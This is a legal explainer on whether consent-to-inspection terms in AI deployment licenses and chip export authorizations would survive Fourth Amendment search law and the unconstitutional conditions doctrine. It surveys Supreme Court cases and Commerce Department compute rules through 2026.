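# Consent-to-Inspection Conditions in AI Licensing and the Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine

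## What is a consent-to-inspection condition, and what search law does it rest on?

A consent-to-inspection condition is a term in a government license under which the license holder agrees in advance to let officials search its premises, records or products. Some American states already attach such terms to licenses for small businesses such as dog kennels. A government could do the same if it licensed the release of AI models or controlled who may buy and run advanced AI chips. In the United States, two bodies of law bear on whether courts would uphold such a term: the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which limits searches by officials, and the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which requires the government to have adequate justification for making people give up constitutional rights in return for government benefits.

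Suppose a company has trained a model and needs a deployment license to release it. The application states that, by accepting the license, the company agrees to unannounced entry into its offices and data centers and to examination of its models. The company would prefer to keep its right to ask for a warrant, but it signs to stay in business. The legal effect of its consent depends partly on how the condition is worded.

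### Three kinds of wording

The simplest arrangement is a law that authorizes inspection without requiring businesses to agree to it. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, for example, empowers federal inspectors to enter workplaces "without delay and at reasonable times". If an employer objects, a court decides whether the search that Congress authorized is reasonable.

A notice clause adds an acknowledgment: "The applicant understands that inspectors may enter under section 12." An applicant who signs this has not consented to inspection and can still argue that section 12 is unconstitutional. The acknowledgment still has some legal weight, because what a business knew about inspections affects how much privacy it could reasonably expect. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals ruling on Kansas kennels, the Tenth Circuit noted that federally licensed gun dealers receive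 a copy of the inspection rules every year. The Supreme Court counted that in the government's favor when it upheld searches of their storerooms.

Under a consent clause, the applicant agrees to the inspection itself or gives up objections to it. In an unusually blunt example, Kansas's kennel statute provides that accepting a license "shall conclusively be deemed to be the consent of the licensee" to entry and inspection, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas in *Johnson v. Smith* (2025). If a judge finds the authorizing law too broad to support a search, officials can still cite the licensee's consent.

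### The warrant rule

The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. It binds the federal government directly and the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. A search is a government intrusion on someone's property or on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. An inspector who enters a locked machine room conducts a search. Copying or testing a company's unreleased model files is very probably a search too, though that is an inference from older cases about papers and records.

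Under the basic rule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), searching private property "without proper consent" is unreasonable unless a valid warrant authorizes it, outside a few carefully defined classes of cases. A warrant is a judge's advance approval. In a criminal investigation, the police can get one only by showing probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the thing they want is in the particular place they propose to search. A consent clause relies on the rule's exception for consent.

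Businesses have this protection as well as households. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court traced it to colonial history, when British customs officers used open-ended warrants to hunt for smuggled goods and merchants felt those searches most sharply. But a company's protection is weaker than a householder's. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, the Court said that officials generally need a warrant to search a home, while a law allowing warrantless inspection of commercial property may be valid. An inspector also needs no warrant to look at whatever the public can see. By that reasoning, an official could presumably question a publicly released chatbot as any customer can, but the same reasoning would not cover access to the files behind it.

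### Administrative warrants

Regulators want to inspect every building or a sample of them, but they rarely have grounds to suspect a particular one. Requiring ordinary probable cause would make these inspections impossible. *Camara* dealt with this problem. In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned that Roland Camara was living in ground-floor space that, according to the inspector, was not approved for residential use. Camara turned inspectors away three times because they had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Camara. It reasoned that without a warrant, an occupant cannot tell whether the law requires an inspection of his home, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has authority to be there, and can find out only by refusing and risking a conviction.

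The Court then made the warrant easier to get. A judge may issue an administrative warrant, the kind used for regulatory inspections, if the agency has reasonable standards for choosing what to inspect, such as the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the neighborhood. The agency does not need to suspect a violation at the particular address. A companion ruling, *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), applied the same approach to a locked commercial warehouse. In *See*, the justices also said that they were not questioning programs that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale, and that courts should judge such programs case by case. These programs are close to AI licensing.

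In *Barlow's*, a federal safety inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. He had received no complaint; the firm's name had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner asked for a warrant and refused him entry. The government's best practical argument against requiring a warrant was that a refused inspector would have to leave and return, giving the firm time to hide its violations. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that an inspector can obtain a warrant *ex parte*, without the owner's knowledge, and then arrive unannounced. It also expected most owners to let inspectors in without a warrant.

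### The exception for closely regulated industries

The government can inspect businesses in a few trades without even this lighter warrant. The Supreme Court has allowed this for liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards, reasoning that anyone who enters such a trade knows that officials watch it closely and so expects less privacy. The trade need not have a long history of regulation. In *Dewey* the Court observed that strictly requiring one would permanently rule out warrantless inspection of new industries such as nuclear power, despite their enormous potential dangers.

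Even in such an industry, a warrantless inspection must meet three criteria, which the U.S. Supreme Court set in *New York v. Burger* (1987) when it upheld a police check of vehicle numbers at a Brooklyn junkyard. First, the government must have a substantial interest behind the regulation. New York's interest was in reducing car theft, with more than 130,000 vehicles reported stolen in 1976. Second, warrantless inspection must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, as it was in *Burger* because stolen parts pass through a junkyard quickly. Third, the inspection program must substitute for a warrant by telling the owner that the search is lawful and what it covers, and by limiting the inspectors' discretion. New York's law confined inspections to business hours and to the vehicles, parts and records that dismantlers had to account for.

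### The chance to object first

Most businesses fall outside that exception, and for them the Court added a procedural guarantee in 2015. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. The justices struck it down by five votes to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, because it gave hotel operators no opportunity for pre-compliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, considers the demand before the owner is penalized for refusing. The requirement is modest, since officers can guard a register while a judge hears the objection, and an owner who does not object needs no hearing. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a commentary published three days after the ruling, likened the likely result to a subpoena, which the recipient may contest before handing anything over.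 But the guarantee applies only "absent consent, exigency, or the like", as SCOTUSblog quotes it.

### Ordinary consent

The leading case on what consent to a search means is *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973). A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that valid consent removes the need for both a warrant and probable cause, but that the prosecution must prove the person gave it voluntarily. An officer in Sunnyvale, California, had stopped a car with a burned-out headlight and asked one of the passengers, Joe Alcala, whether he could search it. Alcala said, "Sure, go ahead," and opened the trunk. The police found three stolen checks under a seat, and the Court allowed their use as evidence to convict another passenger, Robert Bustamonte.

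A judge decides whether consent was voluntary from all the circumstances. Knowing that one may refuse counts in favor of consent, but the government need not prove that the person knew. Pressure defeats consent, even when it is only implied. Giving way to a claim of legal authority is not consent either. The Court pointed to an earlier case in which a 66-year-old widow let officers into her home after they told her they had a warrant. But *Schneckloth* also cites a wartime case in which agents enforcing gasoline rationing pressed a filling-station operator to unlock a room containing ration coupons. The Court accepted his consent, partly because the agents had a right to inspect the coupons anyway.

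A person can also limit the scope of a search they consent to, as the Supreme Court recognized in *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991). For example, they may agree to a search of the trunk but not the glove compartment. Lower courts also generally let people withdraw consent before a search is finished.

### Why a license condition fits badly

Joe Alcala could legally have refused the search and driven on with a warning about his headlight, but a developer that refuses inspection cannot release its model. The developer probably has lawyers and knows exactly what it is signing, so its difficulty is the consequence of refusing rather than ignorance. Kansas went further and declared consent "conclusively" given, which prevents judges from weighing the circumstances as *Schneckloth* requires.

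Figures in Justice Tom Clark's dissent in *See* and *Camara* suggest that many people who admit inspectors under an obligation would refuse if they were free to. In Portland, Oregon, which ran a voluntary home inspection program, residents refused entry on 2,540 of 16,171 visits, about one in six. In San Francisco, where the ordinance obliged householders to admit inspectors, officials met fewer than ten refusals in a year. The comparison is rough because the two cities ran different programs, and Clark cited the figures to show that a warrant requirement would swamp the inspectors.

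The government can reply that nobody has to enter a licensed trade. The Supreme Court made the same point about some businesses in *Barlow's*, quoting an earlier opinion that a businessman in a regulated industry "in effect consents" to the restrictions on him. But the Court was explaining why people in trades like liquor and firearms expect little privacy. In the same opinion, it found only "the most fictional sense of voluntary consent" in the mere fact of running a business that affects interstate commerce. A developer's choice to build AI models falls somewhere between those cases, and where it falls depends largely on whether AI development counts as closely regulated.

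The scope of the consent and the ability to withdraw it are also problems. Alcala agreed to one search of one car by an officer standing in front of him, while the developer agrees to an unknown number of searches over the life of the license, by people it has never met, possibly of models it has not yet built. The agency sets the limits because it wrote the form. The developer may be able to withdraw its consent, but only by putting the license at risk. In Kansas, a kennel owner who refused a routine inspection faced suspension or revocation of the license, and the refusal was itself a crime.

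Consent at a roadside stop replaces the warrant for one search, but consent in a license could replace it for every later inspection. The licensee would then lose the assurances about the inspector's authority and its limits that the Court valued in *Camara*, as well as the hearing that *Patel* requires. If signing were always enough, an agency could avoid *Burger*'s criteria by adding a consent clause to its application form.

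Defenders of such clauses can answer that they often change nothing. If an inspection is reasonable without consent, the applicant gives up no right by agreeing to it. Kansas made essentially this argument in the Tenth Circuit, contending that a condition cannot be unconstitutional if it threatens no constitutional right. The argument is sound for such inspections, but a consent clause matters when the government could not otherwise justify the search. On remand, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that the kennel searches were of that kind. It barred the state from making license renewal depend on consent to them, but let inspectors enter with an owner's "knowing, intelligent and voluntary consent".

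### Whose rights are at stake

AI systems hold no constitutional rights today. When officials search a data center or examine a model, the rights at issue belong to the company and to any people whose privacy the search affects. The immediate question is therefore whether government may require a developer or data center operator to give up its objections to searches in return for permission to operate.

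If a court or legislature someday recognized an AI system as a rights-holder that could object to a search in its own name, courts would have to decide whether the agreement its developer had signed still counted against it. One person's consent can sometimes permit a search of another person's belongings. *Schneckloth* cites a case in which police searched a man's duffel bag with the permission of the cousin who shared it. The justices held that by sharing the bag, the man had accepted the risk that his cousin would allow a search, whereas a model does not choose its developer or the terms of its developer's license.

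## Which AI licenses and compute authorizations already call for inspection?

The clearest existing example of a consent clause for AI hardware is in the export rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls sales of sensitive technology abroad. BIS requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to many countries. Under its validated end user (VEU) program, BIS can approve a customer in advance so that suppliers don't have to apply for a license for each shipment. In return, the customer agrees to inspection and other conditions.

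The program at first covered customers in China and India. In October 2024 BIS extended it to data centers in any other country for which the chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo. BIS expected the extension to bring ten applications, according to the Federal Register (2024).

### Who agrees, and to what

As of June 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, which lists what every application must contain, calls for a statement on the customer's letterhead, signed by someone with authority to bind the company. In it, the company "Agrees to allow on-site reviews by U.S. Government officials" to verify that it is meeting the conditions of its authorization.

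An exporter may file the application, but the customer must sign the statement, so the consent comes from the company whose premises officials would enter. Before the first shipment, the exporter must also obtain a certification with the same contents from the customer and keep it on file.

In the statement's first item, the company acknowledges that it has been informed of the export rules and understands them. In the on-site review item, it agrees to the review itself. The wording is milder than that of Kansas's kennel law because it does not make consent "conclusive" or expressly waive the company's right to object to a particular visit. A company could argue that it had agreed only to reasonable reviews, though whether such clauses are valid at all is a separate question.

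### What officials may review

The stated purpose of on-site reviews is to check compliance with the conditions of the authorization. BIS sets those conditions in its approval letter and adapts them to the risk. According to the Federal Register, a company might, for example, have to secure its buildings and networks, keep out people who work for countries of concern, or refuse to sell those countries computing power above a set threshold. To check that last condition, an official would probably need to know who the data center's customers were and how much computing each one used.

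BIS collects much of this information without a visit. Under the November 2024 version of the program's governing regulation, *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, an approved data center reports twice a year on its stock of controlled chips, when they arrived, how it is using its computing power, and what each current customer does with that power. Applicants also provide a security plan, a description of the network, and the rules on staff access. An on-site review can also take place before approval if the committee of officials that decides applications thinks one is needed.

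BIS may also ask to review the records behind these reports, including on site, and both exporters and their customers must allow it. The duty therefore reaches American companies on American soil, which can invoke the Fourth Amendment. A foreign company would have a much weaker Fourth Amendment claim for a data center abroad.

The clause has few of the limits that the Supreme Court relied on in *Burger*, the junkyard case. It restricts the purpose of a review but not its timing or frequency, and it requires no advance notice. It also does not provide the pre-compliance review that *Patel* required for hotel registers. The data center's customers, whose activities the records describe, do not sign the statement.

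If BIS later stops requiring a license for the chips, the conditions attached to them lapse, but the company must still keep its records of earlier shipments open to review.

### What refusal costs

The regulation lists a company's agreement to on-site reviews among the factors for the committee to consider, along with the company's compliance record and its ability to prevent misuse of its computing power. But the appendix requires every application to include that agreement.

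A company that refuses to sign loses less than a kennel owner would. Under the BIS regulation, failing to obtain VEU status creates no new license requirement and does not disqualify the company from ordinary licenses. The company can still buy chips, but its suppliers must apply for those licenses. The clause therefore looks more like a condition of faster service than a condition of staying in business. But ordinary licenses can carry conditions too, so a company that turns down VEU status may still have to accept inspection to get its chips.

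A company has more to lose by refusing a review after approval than before it. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the authorization, in whole or in part, and a company that has built a data center around a steady supply of chips may find refusal very costly.

### The audit duty of 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much broader set of controls, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule revised the data center authorization, creating a "universal" status, which companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use to build in many countries, and a "national" status for data centers in a single country.

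Companies with either status had a more explicit duty to accept inspection. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required them to keep records for five years, hand them over on request and "cooperate with BIS's auditing of records and facilities". The penalties were also heavier. A company that broke the 2025 terms could lose its status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could deny it export licenses or chip allocations. Under the 2024 rules, a company that failed to obtain VEU status could still apply for ordinary licenses.

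The 2025 rule also provided for checks that did not require a government inspector on site. An accredited private assessor had to attest each year that the data center met federal security standards, and BIS could see the result. Applicants for national status had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country. The rule suggested that one way to do this was to measure how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby. Under the necessity criterion in *Burger*, a company can argue that officials have no need to enter if a remote check would give them the same information.

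None of these terms had much practical effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it never did. The audit duty was still in the published regulations in August 2026.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on November 19, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reports that most of the earlier rule is gone, including its export control on AI model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training.

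It is less certain what happened to the data center VEU program, which BIS created before the AI Diffusion Rule. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, reports that BIS removed the data center framework from the VEU regulation altogether. Elsewhere, the article describes the repeal as erasing the program's "cap structure", meaning the limits on computing power added in 2025. The official summary of the November rule does not mention VEUs, although the part of the regulations that contains the program is listed as amended.

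If BIS removed the whole framework, data centers can no longer seek VEU status, and the on-site review clause now matters only to the older general program for China and India. If BIS removed only the 2025 additions, the October 2024 terms still apply to data centers, including the agreement to on-site reviews. Gayed's statement is more specific because it names the amended section, and it suggests full removal, but a newsletter is weak authority on a point of law. The general program's status is more certain, since it predates the AI Diffusion Rule and repealing that rule would not by itself end it.

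The November rule also introduced a new compute authorization. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power remotely was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not import restricted chips could therefore rent time on them in another country. When it announced the rule, BIS (2026) said the aim was to bring remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipments.

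An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip rated at about 15,800 units. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

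The requirement also applies to data centers that already have their chips. An operator that starts serving such customers above the threshold must get a license, and one that was doing so before the rule came out had 90 days to get one. Gayed gives the deadline as February 17, 2027. Under the rule, an operator that continues without a license may "face future export restrictions".

The official summary requires companies to investigate their customers and those customers' owners, but it contains no consent clause or right of entry. However, BIS will consider license applications case by case and could try to require on-site reviews in individual licenses, as it did in VEU approval letters. An operator would find such a term harder to refuse than a VEU applicant would, because the operator has already bought its chips and signed up its customers. Without the license, it must drop some of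 those customers or risk losing future supplies. In that respect, its position is closer to the Kansas kennel owner's.

For some companies, the government asks for reports instead of a license. The November rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Gayed dates the first monthly reporting cycle to December 1, 2026. Under a separate Federal Register (2026) notice, the United Arab Emirates' government and approved commercial entities have had license-free access to advanced computing items since July 10, 2026.

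### Testing the chips instead of the premises

A separate BIS rule of January 2026 set conditions for licenses to export certain AI chips to China. A supplier may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States, and the company receiving the chips must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

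The rule also requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses from each batch. It must have suitable qualifications and meet conflict-of-interest rules, and no company with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country may control it.

This is an inspection condition, but a much narrower one than the VEU clause. The supplier hands over products for a private laboratory to examine, and no official enters its offices or reads its customer records. It resembles the programs the Supreme Court left undisturbed in *See*, which require a product to pass inspection before it goes on sale. A deployment license could likewise require the developer to submit a model to an outside laboratory for testing. That might still expose valuable secrets, but it would not give officials general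 access to the company's premises.

### Permission to release a model

All of these authorizations concern chips and computing power, but proposals in Congress in 2026 would give the federal government power over AI models themselves. A Senate draft reported in September would let the government block releases, although its sponsors had not published a text by then. That power would work much like a deployment license, because the developer would need the government to allow the release. The government could then ask for access to the model or the premises in exchange.

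A bill from July would authorize the Department of Homeland Security to issue shutdown orders. That power alone would not require developers to give up search rights in exchange for permission to operate. If a developer can release a model without permission and the government can only intervene afterward, the developer never applies for a license that could be conditioned on consent to inspection. If Congress also authorized officials to enter a developer's premises, a court would judge that power as the Supreme Court judged the workplace safety law in *Barlow's*.

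California, New York and Illinois have laws that require disclosure and reporting from developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not require a license to release a model, so it does not make release depend on consent to entry by inspectors. The required reports can reveal sensitive information, but the company gathers and sends it without admitting an inspector.

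The table sets out the main instruments as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Permission at stake | Inspection term | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| General VEU program | Shipments to approved customers in China and India without separate licenses | Signed agreement to on-site reviews; records open to BIS | Predates the AI Diffusion Rule; repeal of that rule would not by itself end it |
| Data center VEU program, 2024 terms | Shipments to approved data centers abroad without separate licenses | Same agreement, plus half-yearly reports on customers and computing use | Reportedly removed in November 2026 |
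| AI Diffusion Rule additions, 2025 | Universal or national data center status | Duty to cooperate with audits of records and facilities; yearly private security assessment | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
| January 2026 chip rule | Licenses to export certain AI chips to China | Independent laboratory tests on samples of chips | Issued in January 2026 |
| November 2026 remote access rule | Licenses for chips in data centers that serve certain foreign companies | Checks on customers and their owners; no entry term in the official summary | In effect since November 19, 2026 |
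| Exemption for US-based companies in five countries | Chip shipments without a license | Reports by the exporter | In effect since November 19, 2026 |
| Senate draft on blocking releases | Release of an AI model | Unknown; no text published by September 2026 | Proposal |
| California SB 53 | None; no license needed to release a model | Published safety framework and incident reports | Enacted in 2025 |

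## What does the unconstitutional conditions doctrine forbid, and why?

BIS has no duty to let a foreign data center buy advanced chips. The argument that the greater power includes the lesser holds that a government that may withhold a benefit completely may also grant it on terms. On this view, BIS may approve the purchase on condition that the data center admits inspectors, because an operator that dislikes the condition can decline it and be no worse off than if BIS had refused.

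Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, that argument fails for some conditions that require the recipient to give up a constitutional right. Courts allow many such conditions, though, and have never settled on one account of which ones are forbidden.

### The California fruit haulers

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Frost & Frost Trucking Co. v. Railroad Commission of California* (1926) arose from a contract to haul citrus fruit. According to the California Supreme Court's *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1925), the Frosts carried the fruit for a growers' association from Redlands to Los Angeles harbor. They were private carriers, working under individual contracts rather than offering their services to the public at large as common carriers do. California had required common carriers on its highways to get a certificate from the state railroad commission, which controlled their rates and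 service. In 1919 the legislature extended the requirement to private carriers, and the commission ordered the Frosts to stop hauling until they had a certificate.

California's highest court conceded that the state could not turn a private carrier into a common carrier simply by ordering it to. But the court reasoned that because the state could keep private haulers off its highways, it could let them on in exchange for making their trucks available to the public, and that haulers who disliked those terms could stay off the roads.

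The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice George Sutherland's majority opinion assumed that California could prohibit the use of its highways, but held that the state could not force a private business into public service, or use its power over the highways to obtain a result it had no power to impose directly. The haulers' freedom to refuse did not make the law constitutional, because they could choose only "between the rock and the whirlpool," either giving up a privilege that might be vital to their living or submitting to a burden that might be intolerable. Sutherland also worried that if a state could demand one constitutional right in return for a favor, it could demand all of them in the same way.

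That reasoning exposes a weakness in the argument from the greater power. A state that closes its highways to all private haulers treats them alike, but a state that attaches a condition to highway use excludes only the haulers who insist on their rights. The power to close the highways does not obviously include the power to impose the condition.

Three justices dissented. Oliver Wendell Holmes, joined by Louis Brandeis, quoted an earlier decision on the use of public streets: "the power to exclude altogether generally includes the lesser power to condition". He thought California could license trucking businesses to control traffic. James McReynolds pointed out that California had built and paid for the roads and could have barred private haulers outright, so it had done nothing worse to the Frosts than it could lawfully have done.

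The majority accepted that a state may usually attach whatever terms it likes to a privilege, and it distinguished the California law from one that merely required private carriers to get a certificate and follow rules suited to their own trade. It also observed that the law did nothing to protect the highways. The law's evident purpose was to protect common carriers from competition. *Frost* therefore supports a broad reading, on which government may never require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a license, and a narrower one, on which the condition must at least relate to the licensed activity. An inspection clause in an AI license would be much easier to defend on the narrower reading, since inspectors would presumably be checking the licensed activity.

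Courts have also largely stopped protecting the kind of economic right the Frosts relied on, but the reasoning in their case survived because later litigants used it to defend other rights.

### The teacher and the architects

In the 1940s and 1950s, some states gave tax exemptions and government jobs only to people who swore loyalty oaths, according to *PLF and the history of unconstitutional conditions* (La Fetra, 2023), an article from the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property owners. Disputes over such requirements moved the doctrine toward free speech. By 1972, when it decided *Perry v. Sindermann*, the U.S. Supreme Court could cite decisions on tax exemptions, unemployment benefits, welfare payments and, most often, public jobs.

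The U.S. Supreme Court has held that government may refuse a benefit for many reasons, but not for a reason that infringes constitutional rights, "especially" freedom of speech, because such a refusal penalizes people for using the right. The case involved Robert Sindermann, who taught at a public junior college in Texas under a series of one-year contracts. He testified before legislative committees and publicly supported turning the college into a four-year institution, which its governing board opposed. In 1969 the board declined to renew his contract. The college argued, in effect, that he had no claim because he had no right to another year. The Court rejected that argument and sent the case back so that Sindermann could try to prove the board had retaliated.

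No one had asked Sindermann to sign anything, so *Perry* is relevant even when an agency's license form has no consent clause. If an agency declined to renew a developer's license because the developer had once asked an inspector for a warrant, the developer could make Sindermann's argument. It would have to prove that the request was the agency's reason and persuade a court to extend the principle from speech to searches.

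In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lefkowitz v. Turley* (1973), the closest of these cases to a consent clause, the government did demand a signature. New York required its public contracts to provide that if a contractor was called to testify about state business and refused to answer or to waive immunity, the state could cancel his contracts and had to bar him from new ones for five years. Waiving immunity meant letting prosecutors use his answers against him, despite the Fifth Amendment's guarantee that no one "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". A grand jury investigating bribery, larceny and conspiracy summoned two architects, who refused to sign the waiver. The district attorney notified the agencies that hired them.

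New York argued that architects, unlike state employees, have private clients and so can live without government work. The U.S. Supreme Court saw no constitutional difference, because architects depend on their fees as employees depend on their salaries. It added that an architect might even be worse off, since any firm that hired him could lose its own public contracts. The Court concluded that a waiver obtained "under threat of substantial economic sanction cannot be termed voluntary". In 1977 it applied the same reasoning to a New York law that threatened political party officers with the loss of their posts.

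But under *Turley*, the state could promise not to use a contractor's testimony, or anything derived from it, in a criminal case, and then cancel his contracts if he still refused to talk. The promise entitled the state to the information, so it could penalize him for withholding it, but it could not make him waive his privilege against self-incrimination. The equivalent rule for inspections would let an agency suspend a developer that defies a valid administrative warrant, but would forbid the agency to make the developer waive the warrant requirement in advance.

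The analogy between the Fifth and Fourth Amendments is imperfect. The Fifth Amendment expressly forbids compulsion, so economic pressure bears directly on whether the state has violated it. Under the Fourth Amendment, a search can be reasonable even if the owner had no choice. Corporations also have Fourth Amendment rights against searches but no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination.

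### Conditions inside and outside a program

When government pays for something, it can say what the money is for. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (*AOSI*, 2013), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what else government may require of the recipients. Congress had offered billions of dollars to organizations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, provided that they did not spend the money on promoting prostitution and that they adopted a policy explicitly opposing it. Several organizations challenged the policy requirement, fearing it would hinder their work with prostitutes on preventing infection and force them to censor discussions they paid for themselves.

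The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the pledge by six votes to two. The majority said that an organization that objects to a funding condition must ordinarily decline the money. But it distinguished conditions that define the program Congress wants to fund from conditions that use the money to control speech outside that program. The ban on spending federal money to promote prostitution was of the first kind, which is permissible, and nobody had challenged it. The pledge was of the second kind, because an organization cannot profess a belief while spending federal money and disown it in its other activities.

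Earlier cases had depended on whether the recipient had another way to speak. The Court upheld a restriction on lobbying by tax-exempt charities because a charity could set up a separate affiliate to lobby. It struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters because a station that got one percent of its budget from the government could not editorialize even with private money.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling, thought the line between inside and outside the program had nothing to do with the First Amendment. He would have asked whether the condition was relevant to the program and whether it actually coerced anyone. He thought the pledge was relevant and called it "the reasonable price of admission", since organizations remained as free to refuse it as they were before the program existed.

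A license is not a subsidy, so *AOSI* does not apply directly to inspections. If a court borrowed its distinction anyway, examining a licensed model would probably fall inside the licensing program, but searching the developer's unrelated research would fall outside it. The majority admitted that its line was "hardly clear", because a legislature can always redefine a program to include the disputed condition. Congress might define the licensed activity as running an AI business that is open to inspection at all times, which would put every search inside the program. The Court has said that it will not always accept such relabeling, but it has no test for identifying it.

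### Taking a consent clause through the analysis

These rulings suggest that a court could begin by asking whether the government could impose the same burden by direct command. In *Frost* everyone agreed that it could not. In *AOSI* the majority observed that a law simply ordering organizations to oppose prostitution would plainly violate the First Amendment. For a consent clause, the court would ask whether the same searches would be lawful under a statute that authorized them without mentioning consent. If so, the case should end there, as Kansas argued about its kennels, but if not, the clause takes away a constitutional right.

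The applicant need not be entitled to the benefit. Sindermann had no right to a new contract, and the Court assumed that the haulers had no right to use the road. But the government must be withholding the benefit because the applicant will not give up the right, so a developer that loses its license for failing a safety test has no claim under the doctrine, even if it also objected to the consent clause.

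How much the applicant must stand to lose is less certain. In *Turley*, the Court referred to a "substantial" sanction, while the majority in *AOSI* refused to limit the doctrine to offers that nobody could realistically turn down. VEU status is a useful test case because a company without it can still apply for ordinary licenses. Losing a faster procedure might not count as coercion under Scalia's approach, but it could under the majority's, though a judge might still give it little weight.

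If the applicant gives up a real right to avoid a real loss, the government has to justify the condition. *The Unconstitutional Conditions Vacuum in Criminal Procedure* (Levine, Nash and Schapiro, 2024) lists the considerations that recur in the Supreme Court's opinions: the strength of the government's and the individual's interests, whether the condition is germane to the benefit, and whether it is proportionate to the interest it serves. The weight of each depends heavily on which right is at stake.

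### Different tests for different rights

The table follows Levine and colleagues' account, with *Turley* added.

| Setting | What the Supreme Court asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by organizations that receive public money | Does the condition define the program or control speech outside it? | The Court upheld limits on abortion counseling in a federal family-planning program (1991) |
| Speech by public employees | Does the need for efficient public service outweigh the employee's interest in speaking? | The Court struck down a ban on paid speeches and articles by lower-level federal staff (1995) |
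| Property owners who need building permits | Nexus and rough proportionality | The Court rejected a demand for public access across a beachfront lot (1987) |
| Federal grants to states | Has financial pressure become compulsion? | The Court ruled against the terms of a Medicaid expansion (2012) |
| Self-incrimination | Has the state offered immunity in place of the privilege? | The Court rejected New York's waiver requirement (1973) |
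| Searches and most other criminal procedure rights | Ordinary rules on reasonableness and waiver, without the doctrine | The Court has relied on other reasoning for warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries |

The last row is the most relevant to consent clauses and the least helpful to licensees. Levine and colleagues write that the doctrine is "nowhere to be found" in the Supreme Court's cases on searches, plea bargains and similar exchanges, although lower courts have sometimes applied it there. In *Turley*, the Court did protect people from being pressured into waiving a criminal procedure right, but it relied on the Fifth Amendment's own ban on compulsion and did not mention unconstitutional conditions.

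Levine and colleagues consider it unfair that courts carefully scrutinize the bargains faced by landowners and organizations with federal grants, but not those faced by people accused of crimes, who are usually more vulnerable to pressure. An AI developer would resemble the well-funded litigants who tend to benefit from the doctrine, but it would be asserting a right against searches, which the Court has not used the doctrine to protect. A developer's lawyers would therefore benefit from presenting a consent clause as a demand for access to property, and the government's lawyers from presenting it as a question of whether a search is reasonable.

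If a state created a deployment license, its courts could find that a consent clause violated the state constitution even if it satisfied the U.S. Constitution. Levine, Nash and Schapiro (2022), in *Are State Constitutional Rights for Sale?*, urged state courts to develop their own versions of the unconstitutional conditions doctrine instead of copying the federal doctrine.

### What the theories would make of a search clause

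*Unconstitutional Conditions and the Constitutional Text*, a law review article, argues that the case law lacks a coherent account of when and why a conditional offer violates the Constitution. Scholars have offered several accounts, which are easiest to compare through an example. Suppose a developer must consent to unannounced searches for as long as it holds a deployment license, and a statute authorizing those searches without consent would be invalid.

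Compulsion cannot separate lawful conditions from unlawful ones, because most prices put pressure on the buyer. Many people's first reaction is that the developer has no real choice, and La Fetra compares such demands to an armed robber's "Your money or your life!" But Robert Hale, a legal scholar, argued in 1935 that anyone who pays for a commercial necessity pays under compulsion.

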